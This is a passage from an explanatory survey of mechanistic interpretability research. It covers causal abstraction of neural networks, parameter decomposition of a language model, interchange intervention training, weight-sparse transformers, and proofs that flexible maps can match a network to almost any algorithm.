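Saulus and colleagues look for variables that the network's neurons share. They assume that groups of neurons influence later neurons only through a small number of hidden quantities, called factors. This means that the table of arrows between neurons has a low Boolean rank, so it can be built from a few patterns of connections.

The thirteen-variable network has this structure, with five factors:

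| Factor | Computed from | Influences |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ and x₂ | the first two hidden neurons |
| x₃ − x₄ | x₃ and x₄ | the next two hidden neurons |
| a | the first two hidden neurons | ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and the neuron that holds a |
| b | the next two hidden neurons | ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and the neuron that holds b |
| \|a − b\| − 0.99a − 0.99b | the second hidden layer | the output |

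If we leave out the neurons and keep the factors, we get a causal model with five variables and four arrows. The first factor determines a, the second determines b, and a and b together determine the fifth variable. This is close to our original circuit, but nothing in it is labeled as equality. A person still has to notice that a is 0 exactly when the first pair is equal.

Saulus and colleagues prove four results:

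- **The factors form an abstraction.** If the network has this structure, the model made of factors is a uniform transformation of it, in the sense that Beckers and Halpern defined.
- **The arrows determine the factors.** This holds if every factor has anchors, meaning at least one neuron that influences only that factor and at least one that only that factor influences. The factors are then unique, apart from the order in which we list them.
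- **The values are unique up to scale and starting point.** This requires factors that are weighted sums of neurons and can take any real value. Without some such restriction, any reversible recoding of a factor would fit equally well.
- **Better training gives a better abstraction.** If the learned rules are smooth enough, the training objective puts a limit on the average error of the abstraction.

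In our network, the second-layer neurons that hold a and b are anchors, because each depends on only one factor. If we removed them, the factor a − b would be enough to describe the rest of that layer, and the method would have no basis for separating a from b. Requiring anchors is less strict than requiring constructive abstraction, because most neurons can still belong to several factors.

The approach also translates interventions that constructive abstraction has to leave out. For example, fixing only the first hidden neuron at 1 has no matching intervention in the circuit of equality gates. In the model made of factors, it changes the rule for a from ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to 1 + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

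In practice, nobody knows the factors in advance, so Saulus and colleagues learn them by gradient descent. The researcher chooses the number of factors. The algorithm then searches for a graph with no loops, few arrows, and anchors for every factor, along with rules that predict each neuron from earlier ones. The few-arrows condition matters because trained networks have many weak arrows.

They first tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 known factors. When at least one of the two kinds of rule was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. This average makes the method look better than it is, because even a random rotation that mixed the true factors together scored between 0.64 and 0.70 in six of these settings. The method scored between 0.73 and 0.93 in the same six, which was clearly better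 than the rotation in its best setting but only slightly better in its worst. When both kinds of rule were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, as expected from the theory.

They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether it is divisible by 2 and by 3. The method had to find three factors in the networks' 96 hidden neurons. On a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relations, the factors scored 0.72 on average for the expected concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2.

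The evidence for divisibility by 3 was weaker, with a dependence of only 0.32. Saulus and colleagues say they can't tell whether the method failed to find this variable or the networks use a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. They also compared the factors with concepts they had thought of themselves, so this test still relied on human guesses. And a correlation shows only that a factor contains information about a concept. They leave it to future work to test whether changing a factor changes the network's behaviour as the abstraction predicts.

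### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. Each unit is a weight matrix that measures its input along one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to its output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each unit by these two directions and a function that determines when the network uses it.

The first layer of the thirteen-variable network splits into two units:

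W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, with u₁ = v₁ = (1, −1, 0, 0) and u₂ = v₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1).

The first unit computes x₁ − x₂, then adds the result to the first hidden neuron and subtracts it from the second, before the ReLU. The second unit does the same for the other pair. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first unit contributes nothing, so the network needs only the second unit, and we can remove the first without changing the output.

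Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper and more reliable version of an earlier method of this kind. In toy models built with known mechanisms, it identified those mechanisms more accurately, and it could handle slightly larger models. In April 2026 a bigger team extended it to a complete language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require four things of a decomposition:

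- The units add up to the network's actual weights.
- The network needs as few units as possible on any one input.
- We can remove the other units in any combination, completely or partly, and the output stays the same.
- Each unit is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is stricter than asking whether we can remove all the other units together. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, both pairs in our network differ and the output is true. If we remove both first-layer units, both pairs look equal and the output is still true. But if we remove only one, the output becomes false. The network therefore needs both units on this input, but if we had only tested removing them together, we would have concluded that it needs neither.

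The requirement also rules out a decomposition that just memorises the data. Such a decomposition could have a separate unit for every training input, each producing the right output by itself. Only one unit would be needed at a time, but we would learn nothing from the units about how the network works. This decomposition fails the requirement because leaving some of the other units partly switched on would spoil the output.

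To apply the requirement, a second network estimates the importance g of each unit on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each unit by a strength m between g and 1, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original output and the new one. It can't try every combination of strengths, so it uses some random ones and some that it has chosen to do as much damage as possible. The full training objective is

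L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder.

The first two terms penalise changes to the output under the worst strengths found and under random ones. The third penalises using many units on an input, and the fourth penalises units that do several unrelated jobs. The fifth keeps the units' sum close to the original weights. The β's set how much each term counts.

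### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to and from the residual stream. They found about 10,000 active units, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different units in place. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well.

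| Units in place | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All units | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed units, with random strengths for the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed units only | 2.94 | 12% |

The needed units keep much of the model's ability, but the part they lose took most of the model's training to gain. The decomposition also fails the third requirement if the search for damaging combinations is thorough enough. After 20 steps of search, the divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the decomposition shouldn't have to be perfectly robust, since a thorough search can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but they don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

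The method handles attention well, which is where attribution graphs are weakest. One unit in the query weights and one in the key weights together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. A circuit with whole heads as nodes would split this mechanism among them. In another example, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to closing an angle bracket. Removing two MLP units together reduces this to 0.046, and the model shifts to other closing symbols.

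The number of units the method uses also seems to reflect the network itself. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed it eight times as many units, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 in these runs. As transcoders got larger, they kept dividing their features into narrower ones. The method also predicted text better than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this clear advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same range of objectives.

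They also tried to edit the model by hand. They chose a unit that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and changed its output direction so that the model would follow that character with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, though the researchers admit that they picked a favourable case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed other text less.

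A forum post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". One reader doubted this because the method relies on each unit being needed only occasionally, while the most important mechanisms may be active on most tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method found the two attention units for recent tokens even though they are needed almost everywhere. The method would struggle, however, if a layer had many mechanisms that were all active on every token.

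### Who supplies the meaning?

| Method | What it assumes | What it returns | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Few features are active at once, and we can take the attention patterns as given | A graph for one prompt | Labels the features and groups them |
| Neuron dependency graphs | A neuron's on/off state is informative enough | Implications between neurons across a dataset | Works out what the neurons represent |
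| Unsupervised discovery | Neurons interact through a few factors, each with anchors | A general causal model with unnamed variables | Chooses the number of factors and names them |
| Parameter decomposition | The network needs few parts of its weights on any input | A set of weight units | Labels the units and traces how they interact |

Only unsupervised discovery returns a small causal model that covers all inputs, and the evidence for it so far comes from simulations and very small networks. The methods that work on language models return parts, or a graph for one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an attribution graph isn't a complete computational graph, because it shows how strongly one node influenced another but not the rule that connects them. We therefore couldn't use it to calculate the output without the original model.

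Language models can already do some of the labelling. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found human ones more reliable. The automatic labels in the 2026 decomposition did not mention that two attention units were mainly active just after the first token of a text. People make similar mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They noticed only because they could check the feature on every two-digit addition, which isn't possible for other features, such as one about harmful requests.

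Bushnaq and colleagues plan to automate the tracing of interactions as well. A language model could go further and propose the whole high-level model, but a fair test would need networks with no published explanation, which rules out the names circuit.

A proposed label can be useful even if it is unreliable, because we can test it. The graph for 36 + 59 suggests a small model with one variable for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. We could then use interchange interventions to test this model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, including the case where the graph's prediction failed.

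## Can a network be trained so that a small graph describes it?

So far we have looked for small graphs that describe networks that are already trained. We can also train a network to be easier to describe. One way is to choose a small causal model in advance and train the network to follow it. Another is to allow the network very few connections, so that the graph of whatever it learns has few arrows.

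### Teaching a network to follow a chosen graph

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, which defined IIA, also introduced interchange intervention training (IIT). It turns the swaps we have used as tests into training examples:

1. Choose a small model H, one of its variables V, and the neurons Z that should hold V.
2. Pick a base input b and a source input s. Run H on b with V fixed at its value on s, and treat the output as the correct answer.
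3. Run the network on b with Z fixed at its values on s.
4. Compute a loss that is large when the network's output differs from that answer.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs, mixed with ordinary training.

In our earlier notation, the loss is

L = Σ Loss(N(b; Z ← s), H(b; V ← s)).

IIT trains a network's weights so that the variable is represented where the researcher has chosen. DAS uses almost the same loss, but it keeps the weights fixed and learns where to find the variable.

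The paper's smallest example is a network that returns true if both of its input bits are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the output is true if they add up to more than 1. The network is right on all four inputs. The small model has one variable for each bit, and we map the first bit's variable to the first neuron. If the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, the small model predicts true after we swap in the first variable's value from the source. But the same swap in the network leaves the neurons holding 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it returns false. The network passes 26 of the 32 possible tests, an IIA of 81%. One training step on this pair raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowers the threshold to about 0.95, and the network then passes all 32 tests.

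If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network passes every interchange intervention on that variable. The paper proves that a small model with V as its only intermediate variable is then an abstraction of the network. But as with the stored-pairs hypothesis, a variable can pass a test that compares only outputs even if it contains more detail than the neurons hold.

### What the early experiments showed

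In one experiment, the network was given four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The small model described only this pointing, so the network still had to learn to recognize the handwritten digits. During training, some digits never appeared in certain positions. For example, the bottom-left digit was never 4, 5 or 6. The test pictures put digits in positions where they had never appeared in training.

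| Training | Accuracy on test pictures | IIA on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 21% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures made by swapping digits | 91% | 92% |
| IIT, swapping only within the same position | 0.1% | 17% |
| IIT, also swapping between positions | 94% | 95% |

All four networks were right on at least 99% of the training pictures. The third also had an IIA of over 99% on those pictures, so it matched the small model on the kind of intervention used in its training, but on little else. Swaps between positions helped because they could put a 5 from the top right into the bottom left, a combination missing from the training pictures. Training on new pictures with the missing combinations worked almost as well, so this experiment is only weak evidence that IIT generalises better than ordinary training on more varied data.

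IIT also helped a network follow commands to reach an object in a grid. On new combinations of colour and shape, accuracy rose from 56% with ordinary training to 74% with IIT. A more conventional method, which trained the same neurons to predict the small model's variables, reached 77%, and using both methods gave 80%. When the commands required longer sequences of actions than in training, accuracy was 6% with ordinary training, 10% with IIT and 26% with both methods together.

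Interpretability improved most clearly on the quantifier sentences. BERT reached nearly 100% on both accuracy and IIA when the researchers mapped the variable for the sentence's object to layer 6 or later. The network trained on extra examples instead had very low IIA.

### Training the explanation instead

IIT can only teach an algorithm that the researcher already has, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out. It therefore suits problems where we know part of the structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes, and warns that different mappings between the causal graph and the network can give different results.

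In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (December 2025) used IIT to train an explainer for a network without changing the network. They studied networks that classify a picture together with a text, such as a meme that may be offensive. In these networks, an encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses the numbers to pick a label. CAuSE gives the encoder's numbers to GPT-2 small, which writes an explanation. It then converts GPT-2's output scores into a new list of numbers and gives that list to a copy of the classifier.

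Training rewards GPT-2 for writing explanations that resemble human ones, and rewards the copy for predicting the original classifier's label. The IIT part takes a random 20% of the neurons in both classifiers, swaps their values between two inputs, and rewards the classifiers for giving the same output afterwards. A penalty also keeps the two classifiers' weights similar.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested the explainer by altering the encoder's numbers so that the original classifier changed its answer, then checking whether the explainer's answer changed in the same way. Their main score combines this agreement with the share of cases in which GPT-2 wrote something usable. CAuSE scored higher than versions without the swaps and the weight penalty in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. The difference varied a lot. On hateful memes, CAuSE scored 53 for one classifier, while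 the best of the other versions scored 18, but for another classifier CAuSE scored 25 and the best other version scored 45.

When one classifier answered yes to "Is a storm going on?", CAuSE gave the explanation "yes because it is black and white". This may expose a shortcut, as Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest, but showing the classifier the same picture in colour would test that more directly. The swaps make the two classifiers behave alike but don't test the sentence GPT-2 writes. GPT-2's output scores could carry the encoder's numbers to the copy even if the sentence gave the wrong reason.

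### Networks with a known answer

A network that follows a known algorithm is useful for testing the methods in earlier sections, because we can check whether they find that algorithm. The compiler Tracr produces such networks by translating short programs directly into transformer weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition. This may help explain why ACDC, when it replaced activations with zeros, worked so much better on compiled programs than on the names task.

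Gupta and colleagues therefore used IIT to train more ordinary transformers to follow the compiled ones' circuits. They found that IIT alone can let neurons outside the mapping affect the output, because it never intervenes on them. Suppose the small model computes 3x + 2, and the network adds 2 to the sum of three neurons, which hold 3x, x and −x. If we map only the first neuron, the network passes every interchange intervention, because the other two cancel. But if x is 1 and we copy the second neuron's value from a run where x is 5, the output becomes 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9 instead of 5.

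In networks trained with ordinary IIT, some parts outside the intended circuit had large effects on the output. A stricter version of IIT also swaps parts outside the mapping and penalises any change in the output, which mostly removed these effects. Those parts can still add a constant to the output, and that contribution may vary on inputs unlike those in training.

The InterpBench suite contains 86 of these transformers. Of these, 85 follow short programs and one follows a simplified version of the names circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on 16 of the programs and the names circuit:

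- ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing that selects nodes. Conmy and colleagues' own comparison had not settled this.
- Attribution patching with integrated gradients was competitive with ACDC.
- Plain attribution patching did poorly.

The last result is surprising, because plain attribution patching did well on the language models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. That benchmark mostly scored how well a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, while InterpBench tests whether a method finds the right parts. InterpBench also uses small transformers that each do only one task, so Gupta and colleagues say these networks have too few features to show superposition. A method that succeeds on them could still fail on a language model.

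### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited how many connections the network could have, rather than choosing an algorithm. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of remaining weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. They also limited activations, but less strictly, keeping about one in four.

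The causal graph of a weight-sparse network therefore lacks most of the arrows in an ordinary network's graph. A neuron with few connections also can't easily be part of a pattern spread over hundreds of neurons, so training tends to give a concept its own neuron.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and extracted a circuit for each task as follows:

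1. Treat every neuron, attention channel and connection point with the residual stream as a node, and every nonzero weight between nodes as an edge.
2. Give each node a switch. Turning it off fixes the node at its average value over the training text.
3. Use gradient descent to find switches that keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen loss, usually 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

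The sparse and dense models predicted code about equally well overall. At the same task loss, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense models' circuits. Turning off only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the model needed those nodes.

### How one model closes a quotation

Python lets a programmer put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

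- In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

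We could write this as a causal model with one intermediate variable, the type of the opening mark. Unlike the variables that DAS found in Alpaca, this one occupies a single neuron, so we don't need a rotation to find it. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit by following these edges, without a set of test prompts.

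A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Longer text can lower this average. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. The model should therefore close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full network did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

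This is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted a mistake that the researchers had not used to find it. But they examined only three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The bracket circuit's six main channels had 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

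### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

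Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before each attention layer and MLP. For part of the training, they ran some layers in one model and the rest in the other, and trained the combination to match the dense model's output. They then changed a node for quotation type in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a node that indicated whether a line should end in a colon had a smaller effect.

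These experiments show that the bridges can locate useful directions in a dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Other researchers have tried to avoid training a sparse model from the start. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes attention sparse in models after their main training, and reports that they predict text as well as before. It also warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) keeps the existing network but rewrites its weights in terms of sparse factors. Zhang (2026) reports in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that this gives smaller circuits that match the model equally well.

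### Few arrows do not guarantee clear variables

Zhang tried the easiest method, removing small or little-used weights from a finished network, on a vision transformer that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. For one class at a time, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the network's decisions. In the original network, an average circuit contained 15% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. After 70% or 90% of the weights were removed, the circuits had about a third or a ninth as many weights, roughly what removing weights everywhere would produce. But they had slightly more nodes, so a person who wanted to understand a decision would have at least as many variables to interpret.

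This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result, because they trained their networks to be sparse and counted edges. But it shows that a network can look simpler by edge count even when its variables are no easier to understand.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual weights to zero, one at a time. For each weight, they found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most and asked a language model to write a rule for when the weight matters. For a rule to count as good, keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and work on new text.

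| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, especially in the comparison between the two story models. But most of the remaining weights still have no reliable rule for when they matter, and even where there is a rule, it doesn't describe what the weight contributes to the computation.

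The extracted circuits may also misrepresent the sparse models. A forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found several problems with the extraction method. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. This rule makes no sense, yet the method found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a circuit that predicted the correct pronoun.

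Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used for extraction, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the first person's gender or from the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. But many of the 77 successful extraction runs found circuits that gave the correct pronoun almost no probability, because they used a shortcut that the full model did not rely on.

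The post set missing nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but averages might have given more accurate ones. The post blames the extraction method, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing.

### Can this work for the largest models?

No one seems to have published a case of a frontier model trained to match a small causal graph. Gao and colleagues say their method can't feasibly produce an interpretable frontier model, or fully explain an existing one. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. DAS has worked on Alpaca, a much larger model, but only for one task.

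More complex behaviour may also need much larger graphs. When leogao (2025) announced the sparse models in a forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale. He suggested that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions must involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Gao and colleagues propose two more limited projects. One is to build sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, in the hope that their circuits contain patterns that also occur in larger dense models. The other is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal. Explaining less of the model would save computing power, but the resulting graph would apply only to texts of that kind.

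## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

To test a small model, we need to translate the network's activations into the small model's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for the translation that gives the best score. If it could use any translation at all, a good score might be due entirely to the translation rather than the network. Philosophers raised the same worry about physical objects and programs long before it came up for neural networks.

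### Does a rock run programs?

In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that an object carries out a computation as long as its physical states can be mapped to the states of the computation so that changes in one follow changes in the other. By 1988, he was arguing that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

Suppose a program switches a light on, off, on and off again, and a rock warming in the sun passes through 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we translate 10 and 12 as "on" and 11 and 13 as "off", the rock runs the program, and with another translation it runs a different program.

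In 1996 David Chalmers replied that a computation usually has several parts, and each must correspond to its own part of the object. These parts must also affect each other as the computation requires, even in situations that never arise. The rock fails this test because its temperature is a single quantity and the program's next step doesn't depend on it in the right way. Constructive abstraction makes similar demands on a network, since each high-level variable needs its own group of neurons. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction as a way to make Chalmers's idea precise.

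But in trained networks, variables rarely have their own neurons, so researchers first describe a layer in new coordinates. This restores some of the freedom that Chalmers took away. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit with two gates. D₁ compares inputs one and two, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No gate compares inputs three and four. But we can replace D₂ with a variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, which happens exactly when inputs three and four match. In the new coordinates, the circuit has the same structure as our original circuit of three equality gates.

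This change of variables loses no information, so it satisfies the definition. But the interventions are less natural. To fix the first equality gate at 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also make D₂ depend only on inputs three and four. Many people would doubt that the two-gate circuit "really" compares those inputs.

### What the theorem assumes

DAS allows only rotations of a layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow every invertible change of variables within each layer, a network that solves a task perfectly can be matched to any algorithm for that task, provided that a few conditions hold. The match covers all interchange interventions, including those that copy values from a run that already included a swap. It doesn't cover activations that neither an input nor a swap can produce.

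| Condition | What it requires | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended | Inputs that can be any real number, unlike texts and digital images |
| Injectivity | Different inputs always give a layer different activations | Layers that discard information |
| Surjectivity | For each possible output, some activations of the layer make the network choose it without a tie | Language models that can never choose certain tokens |
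| Enough room | The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and a spare neuron in every layer | Very small networks |
| Correct answers | The network gives the right output on every input | Untrained networks, and trained ones that make mistakes |

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network. A network that adds numbers doesn't match an algorithm for sorting them.

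Our thirteen-variable network is not injective, so no choice of hidden coordinates could match it to the rival circuit that compares x₁ with x₃.

Larger networks may never discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is almost certain to be injective if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran a small trained network on 1.28 million random inputs and found no two with the same hidden activations in any of ten repetitions.

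### How the proof works

Suppose another network solves our four-bit task, and its hidden layer has a different state for each of the 16 inputs. We want to match it to the rival circuit, and V is the variable that records whether x₁ equals x₃. A simplified version of the proof has four steps:

1. Number the inputs from 0 to 15, and choose new coordinates for the hidden layer so that each coordinate identifies the input by itself. With two coordinates, input 5 becomes (5, 5) and input 9 becomes (9, 9).
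2. Assign the first coordinate to V and leave the second one spare. A table gives the value of V for each input number.
3. Copy the first coordinate from input 9 into a run on input 5. The result is (9, 5), which no ordinary run produces, so we can still choose which activations it stands for.
4. Work out what the rival circuit would return on input 5 with V fixed at its value on input 9. Find unused activations that make the network return the same answer, and let (9, 5) stand for them.

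If we do this for all 240 pairs of different inputs, the network passes every interchange intervention on V. Injectivity makes step 1 possible, and surjectivity ensures that we can find suitable activations in step 4. For infinitely many inputs, the full proof relies on there being more real numbers than inputs, so the unused activations never run out. It then repeats the construction layer by layer for algorithms with more variables.

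The change of variables stores the rival circuit's prediction for every swap, so the network's later layers only have to be capable of producing each answer. We could have matched the network in the same way to any other algorithm that solves the task, so the perfect score is no evidence that the network uses this one.

### Matching networks that cannot do the task

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them by training. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the coordinates but can still be run backwards. Adding layers makes the map more flexible.

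They returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way. With rotations, the match to the model with two separate comparisons became much worse in the third hidden layer. With the flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. So whether we conclude that the network still has separate variables for the two comparisons in the third layer depends on which maps we allow.

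They also tried networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. The most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the first hidden layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the names task, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and it returns the other person's name. With a flexible map in the middle layer, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, although only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task when trained. The two smallest models matched the algorithm less well after training than before, perhaps because training made the information in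 their activations harder for the map to use.

The theorem doesn't predict these matches because it assumes that the network solves the task. When the base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, whatever map we use. The untrained network's answer is still often wrong in this case, while the algorithm's is right, so the algorithm can't be an abstraction of the network in the strict sense. This barely affects IIA because random pairs rarely consist of the same input twice. Checking ordinary runs, without swaps, would therefore rule out the untrained networks, but not a false match to a network that does solve the task.

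The flexible maps also hid the effect of training. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect score throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

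In one case, Sutter and colleagues found that even a flexible map failed to match the object-comparing network to an algorithm whose variable stores the identity of the first object. IIA stayed near 50% on new inputs. A map trained on only 1,000 examples got over 99% of them right, but a map trained on 1.28 million examples didn't get above 55% even on its training data.

The likely reason is that the network only barely keeps inputs apart. In the first hidden layer, the closest inputs for which both comparisons gave the same results were about 20 times closer together than the closest inputs for which they didn't. A trained map has trouble with very small differences, even though a proof can use differences of any size. Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter's team found it strikingly difficult to learn the maps guaranteed by the theorem, which is a fair description of this case but not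 of the others.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. But more complex maps can produce a good score for nearly anything, and we have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

### One small network, 45,000 explanations

We learn nothing about a network from a test that every algorithm passes. If several algorithms pass and others fail, we can rule out the ones that failed, but we still don't know which of the rest the network uses. This second problem is called non-uniqueness or non-identifiability. We saw a mild case earlier, when the equality gates and the stored-pairs hypothesis both passed every interchange intervention.

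Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They counted 56 algorithms of limited depth that build XOR from simpler logic gates. For example, one checks that at least one bit is 1 and that the bits are not both 1, and another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

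They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subgraph as a network of its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, so that the gates agreed with the neurons' activations at every step. There were about 536 readings per circuit on average.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two of the algorithms and tried to match their intermediate gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, counting only those that couldn't be extended to more activations. Both algorithms had at least one.

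Together these give 45,702 explanations. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so adding a neuron that makes no difference can turn one explanation into two. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from small random noise, so the tests have little chance of separating rival algorithms. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not clearly fall further beyond four.

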